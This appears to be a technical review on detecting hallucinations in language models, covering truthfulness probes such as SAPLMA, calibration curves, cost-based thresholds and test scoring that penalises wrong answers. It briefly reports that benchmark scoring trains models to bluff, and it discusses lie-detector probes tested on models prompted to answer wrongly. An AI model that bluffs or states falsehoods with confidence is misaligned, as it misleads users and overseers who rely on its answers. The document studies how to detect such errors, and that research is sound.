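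The assumption that marks do little harm is also in tension with the assumption that readers heed them. A reader who responds to a mark by believing the statement less, without checking it, will doubt true and false statements alike. Under the stricter threshold above, 285 of the 327.5 marked statements are true. If each mark lowered the chance of belief by ten percentage points, readers would lose 28.5 true beliefs and avoid 4.25 false ones, a ratio of 6.7 to one. Marks do little harm only if readers respond by checking, and step-by-step scores made participants in the medical experiment check less.

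Marking some statements also affects how readers judge the unmarked ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These participants rated the labelled headlines as somewhat less accurate than the control group did, and the unlabelled ones, true or false, as somewhat more accurate. The paper uses a Bayesian model to show that this can be rational, because a reader who doesn't know whether an unlabelled headline was checked should allow for the possibility that it was checked and found true. In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines to share, and labelling some of them "TRUE" removed the ambiguity and eliminated the effect.

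That remedy doesn't work for a classifier that scores every statement, because the unmarked statements have passed a check and readers are right to trust them more. In the example, 95% of all statements are true, compared with 98.9% of those the stricter threshold accepts. But readers will also give more trust to the 7.5 false statements that remain, so each may do more harm than it would without any marks. This has little effect on where to set the threshold. Raising the cost of a false acceptance from 10 to 12 moves the acceptance threshold only from 0.95 to 0.958.

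Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that readers who see a mark at least know there is something to check, while an accepted falsehood gives them no hint. This is a good argument for statements such as drug doses, where a cost ratio well above 13.6 is easy to defend and it is reasonable to mark every doubtful dose even if most turn out to be correct. It doesn't justify the same threshold for a paragraph of film trivia, where the base rate may be just as high but an error does little harm. The experiments asked people about eight, 24 or 40 items, too few to show whether readers stop checking once they learn that seven marks in eight are false alarms.

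### Penalising wrong answers in tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to the tests developers use to compare language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests train their models to bluff.

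Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score from answering of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the target. At a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.)

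The scheme is equivalent to the two-way cost rule. Saying "I don't know" when the answer would have been correct gives up one point, which is the cost of a false flag. A wrong answer scores $t/(1-t)$ points less than "I don't know", and this difference is the cost of a false acceptance. The cost ratio is therefore $r = t/(1-t)$, so $t = r/(r+1)$.

A classifier's developer sets and applies the threshold from outside, but here the language model has to judge its own confidence and act on it, so Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target in the instructions. If a test penalises errors without saying how heavily, only a model that is always right can be the best under every possible penalty. If the target is explicit, a single model can adjust to each one, and testers can check whether its answers and error rates change as they should. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty would ideally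 reflect the likely harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as everyone knows them. The developer of a particular product knows its application and users, and so has less reason to choose an arbitrary target.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy" that leaves out hedged answers. "I don't know" withholds the claim, so it corresponds to deleting a statement, not marking it as unsure. The scheme could be extended to hedged answers using the costs from the earlier example. If deleting a true statement costs one point, a confident answer would score 1 if right and −5 if wrong, a hedged answer 0.75 if right and −0.25 if wrong, and "I don't know" 0. The best strategy would then be to answer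 confidently when the probability of being right is at least 95%, hedge between 25% and 95%, and say "I don't know" below 25%, as in the three-way rule.

### "Unsure" and "neither true nor false"

A middle score from a two-class probe is supposed to mean that the statement could be either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that such a score can occur either because the language model is uncertain or because the probe cannot separate true from false in that part of the activations. Without calibration, a score of 0.5 does not distinguish between the two cases.

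They also argue that some statements belong in neither class, because the language model has no information that supports the statement or its negation. They created such statements with invented names that exist neither in the world nor in fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They did the same for medicines and word definitions, and combined these statements with true and false ones about real cities, medicines and words. Their probe, sAwMIL, is in effect three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". A final step converts their outputs into three probabilities that add up to 1. sAwMIL uses the activations for every token of a statement, not only the last.

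Treating the middle of a two-class probe's score range as "neither" wouldn't reliably catch invented statements, even if that range were widened. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested something very close to this approach. They took three existing types of two-class probe, added a statistical procedure that identifies cases where a probe's output doesn't support a single label, and counted those cases as "neither". Across 16 open language models, these probes often labelled invented statements as true or false with confidence, and they did substantially worse than probes trained with "neither" as a third class. A sentence about a medicine that doesn't exist can therefore score above the upper threshold of the three-way rule and be let through as true.

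The third class describes the language model's knowledge, so a correct statement about a real but obscure village could be placed in it, just like a statement about an invented village. The evidence also comes from short English sentences that relate two things, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution that the use of invented names to represent real gaps in knowledge needs further validation.

There are other reasons to withhold a statement besides low confidence. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) list questions that have no agreed answer, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. They tested several ways of deciding when a language model should decline to answer. One of them, a cut-off on the probability that the model gave its own words, made the right decision 14 to 18 percentage points less often on datasets that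 included unanswerable questions than on those with only answerable ones. Part of that gap may be due to differences in difficulty between the datasets. The paper's own method, which reconstructs a question from the model's reasoning and compares it with the user's, had gaps of only 3 to 7 points. Dropping the cut-off does not guarantee improvement, though, since two other methods without one had gaps of more than 20 points in reading comprehension.

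A classifier with a third class still needs a threshold based on costs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the three-class probe to describe what language models believe, and interprets "neither" as suspended belief. It counts a statement as believed if "true" is the most probable class, which can happen at a probability as low as about 0.33. That may be a sensible way to describe a model's beliefs, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to show readers. A statement with a probability of 0.40 for "true", 0.35 for "neither" and 0.25 for "false" would count as believed. With the costs used above, accepting it has an expected cost of 2.5 from the chance that it is false, plus any harm from accepting a "neither" statement. Deleting it costs 0.8 and marking it costs 0.5, so the system should mark it.

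## Why a probe scores plausible false statements as true

The cost rules above need probabilities, and SAPLMA's raw scores were poor estimates of them for statements written by a language model. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside their training data and let it write the next sentence. They discarded sentences that stated no fact, such as "I'm not familiar with the Japanese versions of the games", which left 245. Three people checked these by web search, and by majority vote 48.6% were true. SAPLMA, trained only on the six-topic dataset, scored about 70% of the 245 sentences above 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell guessed that the probe classifies any plausible sentence as true.

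### How many falsehoods got through

The paper gives no separate error rates for these sentences, but the published figures are enough to estimate them. Let $a$ be the share of true sentences that SAPLMA accepted and $b$ the share of false ones. At the 28th layer, which had the highest accuracy (63.6%),

$$0.486\,a + 0.514\,b = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.486\,a + 0.514\,(1-b) = 0.636$$

Adding the equations gives $a \approx 0.85$, and subtracting them gives $b \approx 0.56$. SAPLMA therefore accepted about 101 of the 119 true sentences and 71 of the 126 false ones, so it accepted nearly four false sentences for every true one it rejected.

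These rates are approximate, because Azaria and Mitchell don't say which layer the 70% refers to. With the middle layer's accuracy of 55.7%, the same calculation gives 76% and 64%. If the share accepted at the 28th layer was 65% or 75%, the probe accepted 51% or 61% of the falsehoods, respectively. The probe accepted more than half of the falsehoods under all of these assumptions.

### Falsehoods that a language model writes itself

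OPT-6.7b chose the most probable next word at every step, so even the false sentences in this test consist of words that the model ranked as most probable. Azaria and Mitchell describe how this procedure can produce falsehoods. A language model fixes each word before choosing the ones that follow. Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", so a model may write those words when giving the location of the town of Tiztoutine. The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly and writes "Niger" instead. A model that has begun "Tiztoutine has a population of" must supply a number even if its training text never contained one. There may also be many correct ways to finish a sentence and only a few wrong ones, in which case a wrong ending can be more probable than any single correct one.

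Researchers usually measure how likely a text is with perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more likely text. Unlike the probability of a whole sentence, perplexity doesn't automatically get worse as a sentence gets longer.

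SAPLMA was trained on few plausible false statements, because most of the false statements in its training data came from random swaps. A probe can classify an absurd swap as false because it is odd, without using anything that distinguishes a plausible error from a fact.

This explanation is incomplete, since the training set contained some believable falsehoods. The scientific statements, a tenth of the dataset, include "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density". Random swaps can also produce believable errors when there are few possible values, as with an element's standard state, which can only be solid, liquid or gas.

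### When truth and likelihood go together

If most true statements in the training data are likely and most false ones are unlikely, a probe can do well in training by measuring likelihood, truth or a mixture of the two. Only a test that separates likelihood from truth can show which of these it learned.

Early evidence that probes learn something other than truth came from negated statements. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that the SAPLMA probe, trained on affirmative statements, fails on statements containing "not". They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark (2023) then found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements generalizes to other topics and sentence types. They also tested whether likelihood was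 a confound.

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negation with a simple model of the activations. They write the activation vector of a statement as

$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and a probe that sees only these learns roughly the direction $t_G + t_P$. Negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Measured along the learned direction, that difference is proportional to $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, which is zero if the two vectors are equally long. The activations still separate true from false, with an AUC of 0.98 along $t_G$, but the training data gave the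 probe no reason to prefer that direction.

Likelihood could mislead a probe in the same way. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They showed Llama 3.3 70B questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. After this, the model was more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. They then measured how well existing types of probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The table gives the results for most of these types, described by what they were trained on.

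| Training examples | AUC when false answers are the likelier ones |
|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (two versions) | 0.40 and 0.59 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same conversation | 0.64 |
| Role-play scenes with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.72 |
| Plain and negated facts, true and false | 0.98 |
| The same facts, placed in a chat format | 1.00 |
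| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an honest or false reply | 1.00 |

The probe with an AUC of 0.40 ranked the false answer above the true one more often than not, which may be a result of its training. A true fact is likely to follow an instruction to be honest and unlikely to follow an instruction to be dishonest, so likelihood separates the training examples as well as honesty does. The probes trained on plain and negated facts did much better, perhaps because truth and likelihood coincide less closely in negated sentences. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true, but few people would write it.

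Likelihood can therefore mislead some probes, but not all. The wrong answers in the Llama test were likely only because the prompt rewarded them, and Llama might well have answered correctly without that prompt. In Azaria and Mitchell's test, OPT-6.7b may have written a false sentence because it hadn't learned the correct fact. A perfect AUC on the Llama test doesn't show that a probe would detect that kind of error.

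### A match with what the model has stored

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could make a model's own falsehoods look true. The researchers trained very small language models on artificial sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Both attributes were correct in some sequences and random in the rest. The models first memorised each subject's usual attribute. Later they began to compare that stored attribute with the one in the text, because a wrong first attribute meant that the second would probably be unreliable too.

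In their simplest version of the network, the comparison works by cancellation. The subject and the attribute each add two terms to the activations, with strengths $\alpha_1, \beta_1$ and $\alpha_2, \beta_2$. If the written attribute differs from the stored one, the squared length of the sum is

$$\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2 + \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2$$

If the two match, the terms partly cancel, and the squared length is smaller by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. When all four strengths equal 1, the squared length is 4 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Normalisation turns this difference into one that a linear probe can detect.

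In this artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training text. If real language models work in a similar way, a false statement that matches what the model has memorised produces no mismatch, and the activations for it look like those for a true statement. The Tiztoutine sentence could be different, because if a model has stored "Morocco" but its earlier words forced it to write "Niger", its activations might still reflect the mismatch. A probe would then detect some of the model's own falsehoods and miss others, much as SAPLMA did.

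This extrapolates from a single-layer network. Ravfogel and colleagues built their artificial data because natural text mixes truth with style, topic and word frequency, and a probe trained on a large model could pick up any of these as well.

### Familiar wording

A score might also depend on how closely a sentence resembles text from the language model's training. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the wording of Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three question sets less familiar. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each version, so a decline in performance would reflect the language model's activations and not just a difference between the wording used to train a probe and the wording used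 to test it.

On the original statements, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation noise and Yoda-style word order lowered the AUC in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it further, although perplexity barely changed. Negation had almost no effect on AUC or perplexity, which fits the finding that SAPLMA's trouble with "not" comes from its training data.

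Haller and colleagues measured whether true and false statements can be told apart, and found that unfamiliar wording made this harder. This helps explain why SAPLMA gave lower scores to the true statements with the misspelt "Kevin Duarnt" and the rare word "basketeer", but it doesn't explain high scores for false statements. OPT-6.7b's own sentences were about as familiar to it as text can be, so on this evidence the true and false ones should have been easier to tell apart than oddly worded statements.

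Familiarity could still have raised the scores if the probe treated fluent wording as a sign of truth. Many of the true template statements are awkward, such as "The llama has a diet of herbivore". Sentences that a language model writes freely may read more naturally than the training statements, and such a probe would then score all the model's sentences too high, whether true or false.

### Confident errors

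Language models can assign a high probability to a wrong answer even when they can produce the right one. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues found trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put harmless text before them. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across three models, two question sets and four kinds of added text, the models got between 4% and 14% of these questions wrong.

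Simhi and colleagues used three measures of certainty, including the probability of the answer's first token, to find confident errors. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. A probe that tracked only certainty would accept these errors as true.

In this experiment, methods that withheld low-certainty answers worked well on errors in general but much less well on confident ones, while the probes lost little performance. The activations must therefore contain some information about correctness beyond the model's certainty. Unlike SAPLMA, however, these probes were trained on the model's own errors. A probe did best on confident errors when the researchers raised the share of such errors in its training data to 65%, though it beat existing methods by only one to five percentage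 points. The added text also induced these errors, and errors that arise without it may behave differently.

### Statements with disputable labels

Some of SAPLMA's apparent mistakes may be due to disputable labels. All three judges labelled "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. They suspect that sentences a language model writes freely are often less clearly true or false than template statements. The judges agreed with one another 97.8% of the time, but they could agree on a disputable label if they all read the sentence the same way.

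Disputable labels can't account for most of the excess. SAPLMA accepted about 172 sentences, but only 119 were labelled true. For wrong labels to explain the whole difference, 53 of the 126 sentences labelled false would have to be true. Azaria and Mitchell also asked GPT-4 to classify the sentences, and its labels differed from the judges' on only about 38, counting differences in both directions and GPT-4's own errors.

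They take the success of a higher threshold as some confirmation that the truth of these sentences is more subjective. This is weak evidence because a higher threshold would help whenever scores are too high, whatever the cause.

### Evidence that plausibility is not everything

If SAPLMA measured only plausibility, it would fail on false statements that are as likely as the true ones. Servedio and colleagues built a dataset to test this. For every true statement in five of the six topics, they inserted every other value of the same property into the template and computed each version's perplexity under the language model. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took to mean that the model had some knowledge of it. They then chose false versions at random, favouring the likelier ones, from those with a perplexity less than 10% above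 that of the true version. The dataset has about 1,600 statements for each model, half of them true, and the false ones often have a lower perplexity than the true ones.

The table shows the average accuracy of probes on the same five topics, at the best layer for each model on the original statements.

| Training data | Test data | Llama 2-7b, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 83% | 72% |
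| Original | Likelihood-matched | 74% | 65% |
| Likelihood-matched | Likelihood-matched | 77% | 64% |

The Llama probe's accuracy of 74% is far above chance, so the probe must have used something besides likelihood. But its accuracy was 83% on the original data, which suggests that likelihood had helped it there, particularly for animals. Accuracy fell from 79% to 58% for animals, but only from 92% to 89% for cities.

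The case is weaker for OPT-6.7b, the model used for the 70% observation. Its probes reached at most 65%, and only 59% at the 28th layer, which had worked best on the generated sentences. Plausibility may therefore explain more of SAPLMA's behaviour with OPT than with Llama.

The last row of the table suggests that the random swaps weren't the main problem, since training on likely falsehoods raised accuracy by only three points for Llama and lowered it by one for OPT. However, the new training sets were much smaller than the original, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Servedio and colleagues caution that perplexity is an imperfect measure of plausibility, because language models often give similar values to sentences from their training data and sentences outside it.

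The 17 statements for which Azaria and Mitchell published SAPLMA's scores support the same conclusion. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" the highest probability, but SAPLMA scored it at 0.03. Of the 70 pairs of one true and one false statement, the true one has the higher probability in only 17 but the higher SAPLMA score in 68. Sentence length distorts this comparison, but averaging the log-probability over the words only raises the first count from 17 to 28 pairs. Azaria and Mitchell chose these examples to show that probability is unreliable, so the exact numbers mean little. The examples do show that SAPLMA can give a low score to a false statement to which its language model assigns a high probability.

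Part of the upward drift may be unrelated to OPT-6.7b. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from BERT, an older language model that had not generated the sentences. This classifier also needed a high threshold, averaging 0.94, which suggests that moving from template statements to free text raises scores in general. But BERT learned by filling in missing words, so its embeddings may reflect plausibility too. The classifier also ranked the sentences so poorly, with an AUC of 0.60, that its best threshold is hard to estimate, and the replication by Servedio and colleagues found a threshold of 0.79.

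### Shifted scores and failed ranking

Raising the threshold can reject high-scoring false statements without rejecting true ones only if the true ones score higher still, as they do when all scores have shifted upward together. If plausible false statements score as high as true ones, any threshold that rejects them also rejects true statements.

One probe can show both problems. Suppose it computes $z = 1.5\,T + 2\,L$ and passes $z$ through the sigmoid, where $T$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $L$ is +1 for a likely statement and −1 for an unlikely one.

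| Statement | $z$ | Score | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and likely | 3.5 | 0.97 | accept | accept |
| False and likely | 0.5 | 0.62 | accept | flag |
| True and unlikely | −0.5 | 0.38 | flag | flag |
| False and unlikely | −3.5 | 0.03 | flag | flag |

If the training set contains only likely truths and unlikely falsehoods, this probe classifies all of it correctly at a threshold of 0.5. On text in which every statement is likely, it labels everything true at 0.5, as Azaria and Mitchell guessed, but its AUC is 1 and a threshold of 0.8 corrects every error. True statements that sound unlikely, such as obscure facts in clumsy wording, score 0.38, below the likely falsehoods at 0.62, so no threshold can classify both correctly. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the AUC is 0.75.

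The AUC distinguishes the two problems because it depends only on the order of the scores. SAPLMA's AUC on the generated sentences was 0.76 at the 28th layer, compared with 0.5 for a probe that gave every plausible sentence the same high score, so a higher threshold could separate some true sentences from false ones. But in 24% of pairs of one true and one false sentence, the false sentence scored higher, and no threshold can classify both sentences in such a pair correctly.

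If the scores of true and false sentences formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 would limit accuracy on a balanced set to roughly 69%, whatever the threshold. Tuning the threshold brought SAPLMA to 71%, about what we would expect from that AUC. Servedio and colleagues also tested answers that the language models had given to trivia questions. Tuning brought no significant improvement there, as we would expect if the scores failed to rank true answers above false ones.

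Fixing the ranking requires a better probe and usually different training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added yes/no questions to the plain and negated facts in their training data. Each question came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the false answer received more than 99% of the probability. The resulting probe had an AUC of 1.00 on their likelihood test. They note that this is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from likelihood.

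Better training data can help the probe only if the model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true. If OPT-6.7b invents a population for Tiztoutine because it never read the real one, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes the wrong number from the right one. Catching that error would require a source outside the model, such as the web searches the judges used.

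## How poor calibration moves the threshold

SAPLMA's most accurate threshold for sentences generated by OPT-6.7b averaged 0.8838 at the 28th layer, which suggests that a sentence scored at about 0.88 was as likely to be false as true. A developer has to find out how often statements with each score are true before applying the cost rule $t^* = r/(r+1)$ to such scores.

### Estimating the calibration curve

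The calibration curve $c(s)$ gives the share of true statements at each raw score $s$. To estimate it, researchers bin labelled statements by score and plot each bin's share of true statements against its average score. For an overconfident classifier, the curve is flatter than the diagonal. It runs below the diagonal at high scores, where the share of true statements is lower than the score, and often above it at low scores.

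In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters made 3,020 forecasts and stated a probability that each was right. Forecasts given a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those given 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. If accuracy rises linearly between these points, it reaches 50% at a stated probability of about 0.79, which is where the threshold should be if both kinds of error are equally bad. A probe on the same model's activations ranked the forecasts about equally well (the two AUCs were 0.756 and 0.758), but its scores were close to calibrated, so its threshold would be near 0.5.

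Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of statements. Equal widths leave some bins nearly empty if the scores cluster, while equal numbers can make one bin cover a wide range of scores. Either way, the precision of each bin's estimate depends on how many statements the bin holds. With 100 labelled statements, half of them true, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction. Splitting the 245 sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's test into ten equal groups would leave about 24 in each, with a margin of about 20 points.

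The usual summary of the curve is the expected calibration error (ECE). For bins with $n_j$ of the $n$ statements, average score $\bar{s}_j$ and share of true statements $\bar{y}_j$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_j - \bar{y}_j\right|$$

An ECE of 0.1 means that scores are off by ten percentage points on average. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and because it averages absolute differences, it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

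Many papers also calculate the ECE from the classifier's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is "true" or "false". This can hide the error that matters for a threshold. Suppose a classifier scores 100 statements at 0.9, of which 80 are true, and another 100 at 0.1, of which none are true. It is 90% confident in all 200 verdicts and 180 of them are correct, so the ECE of its confidence is zero. But a statement scored 0.9 is true only 80% of the time, so a developer who needs accepted statements to be at least 85% likely to be true should flag it.

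### Measured calibration of current detectors

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of their five decision models and gpt-6-sol on five types of hallucination. For four of the decision models (Jev, pplx, d1 and clef), average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.136. The gap was 18 points for the fifth, gpt-6-luna, and 16 points for gpt-6-sol, which had to state its own probabilities. These figures measure confidence in the verdict, so they could understate errors in the probability of truth.

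The researchers also fitted a straight line to the log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a classifier with a sigmoid output, the log-odds of the score are simply the number $z$ before the sigmoid. Their line is

$$\text{logit}(\text{actual share}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{score})$$

Calibrated scores have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and a slope $b$ below 1 indicates overconfidence. The models score the chance of a hallucination, but the slope would be the same for the chance that the response is sound, because switching only reverses the sign of the log-odds. The median slope was 0.54 to 0.58 for Jev, d1 and pplx, 0.44 for gpt-6-luna, 0.36 for gpt-6-sol and 0.96 for clef. If $a$ is zero, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an actual probability of about 77% at a slope of 0.55 and 69% at a slope of 0.36.

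For the decision models, differences between datasets explained 58% of the variation in the gap between confidence and accuracy, while differences between models explained 15%. So a calibration curve measured on one task may be wrong for another, even with the same model. When gpt-6-luna checked responses against supplied documents, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

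Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. If 60% of all answers are correct, a detector that scores every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small language models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.510. The best-calibrated method, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, had an AUC of only 0.527.

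The self-consistency method, which checks how well repeated answers agree, ranked answers better (AUC 0.638) but had an ECE of 0.372. Most of its hallucination scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, while the actual hallucination rates in that range were 39% to 69%. Cherif calls this underconfident because the scores are lower than the actual rates. Converted into truthfulness scores, they are overconfident, because answers scored between 0.80 and 0.95 were correct only 31% to 61% of the time. A developer who sees "underconfident" without checking which kind of score it describes could move the threshold the wrong way.

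The results for probes are more encouraging. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on short factual statements, some of them from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B as it processed answers to exam and trivia questions. They concluded that the probes were calibrated on some of these tasks. The best was a linear probe whose outputs they converted into probabilities with Platt scaling (described below).

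Bao and colleagues then used that probe to filter trivia answers, 55.3% of which were correct. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. A well-calibrated probe could produce these results, because it will accept many wrong answers at a threshold of 0.5 if it scores most answers between 0.5 and 0.8. If false acceptances are costly, the developer of a calibrated probe can use the cost-based threshold. On tasks where the prompt supplied the relevant text, adding worked examples sometimes improved a probe's classification but worsened its calibration, including for a SAPLMA-style network on yes/no questions. Bao and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause.

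Scores can also be too low. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with a Brier score loss to predict whether a judge model's verdict is right. Across six judges, the probes' ECE was between 0.018 and 0.075 on correctness questions like those in their training data. It rose to between 0.067 and 0.190 on RewardBench, an easier test where the judges were usually right, because the probes underestimated how often they were right. A threshold set directly from the cost ratio would then flag too many correct verdicts.

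Training on labels of correct and incorrect answers doesn't guarantee calibration. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) compared several trained confidence estimators on four language models and three sets of exam questions. One existing method, which fine-tunes the language model to judge its own answers, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) that varied from 8% to 45%. The paper's own method, which measures how easily small changes to the activations dislodge an answer, stayed between 4% and 9%. A developer who reuses a published method should therefore measure the calibration curve again for each language model.

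### Where to put the threshold

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the best decision based only on the score is to accept a statement when

$$c(s) \ge t^*$$

A rule based only on the score must treat all statements with score $s$ alike. A share $c(s)$ of them are true, so the cost rule applies to $c(s)$ just as it does to a calibrated probability.

If $c$ never decreases as the score rises, a single threshold on the raw score separates the statements that qualify from those that don't. Setting it where $c(s) = t^*$, or at the jump if the curve skips over $t^*$, gives the same decisions as recalibrating. If the curve never reaches $t^*$, the system should flag everything. This could happen with Cherif's self-consistency method at a cost ratio of 4, which requires 80%, since only 64% of answers were correct overall in the highest-scoring eighth of the sample.

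Suppose SAPLMA's calibration curve for generated sentences was

$$\text{logit}\,c = -0.996 + 0.5\,\text{logit}\,s$$

Azaria and Mitchell didn't publish a curve, so this is only an illustration. The intercept makes $c$ equal 0.5 at a raw score of 0.88, close to their tuned threshold, and the slope is near the medians for Jev, d1 and pplx. To find the raw threshold, set $c$ equal to $t^*$, whose log-odds are $\ln r$:

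$$\text{logit}\,s = \frac{\ln r + 0.996}{0.5}$$

| Cost ratio | Required probability $t^*$ | Raw threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.992 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.9996 |

With a slope of 0.5, doubling the cost ratio quadruples the odds that the raw score must reach, so the thresholds quickly get very close to 1 and to each other. A system that rounds scores to two decimals can't apply most of them. It is easier to set the threshold on $z$, the input to the sigmoid, where these four values are about 2.0, 4.8, 6.4 and 7.9.

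If someone ignores the distortion and sets the raw threshold at 0.8 for a cost ratio of 4, they will accept many statements that should be flagged. Here are the results at several raw scores, with a false flag costing 1 and a false acceptance costing 4.

| Raw score | Share true | Cost of accepting | Cost of flagging | Loss from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 42% | 2.30 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
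| 0.90 | 53% | 1.90 | 0.53 | 1.37 |
| 0.95 | 62% | 1.53 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 79% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 84% | 0.64 | 0.84 | none |

The loss in the last column follows from the two expected costs. Accepting a statement that should be flagged costs $(1-c)\,c_A - c\,c_R$ more than flagging it. Since $c_A = t^*(c_A + c_R)$, this equals $(c_A + c_R)(t^* - c)$. Flagging a statement that should be accepted gives the same expression with the sign reversed. In both cases, the loss per statement is

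$$(c_A + c_R)\,\left|c(s) - t^*\right|$$

wherever the two rules disagree, and zero wherever they agree. At a raw score of 0.80, it is 5 × (0.8 − 0.425), or about 1.9. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this the calibration regret, and averaging it over all statements gives the total price of the wrong threshold. A small error in the threshold costs little, because $c(s)$ is close to $t^*$ for the affected statements.

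Scores can be badly calibrated without causing any loss. If the calibration curve is wrong only below 0.5 and the developer requires a probability of at least 0.8, correcting the curve may change no decisions. The expected calibration error (ECE) still includes those errors, so it is a poor guide to whether recalibration is worthwhile. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The regret they estimated from the calibration curve explained most of the variation in the benefit of recalibrating ($r^2$ = 0.88), while the ECE and three similar measures were barely related to it.

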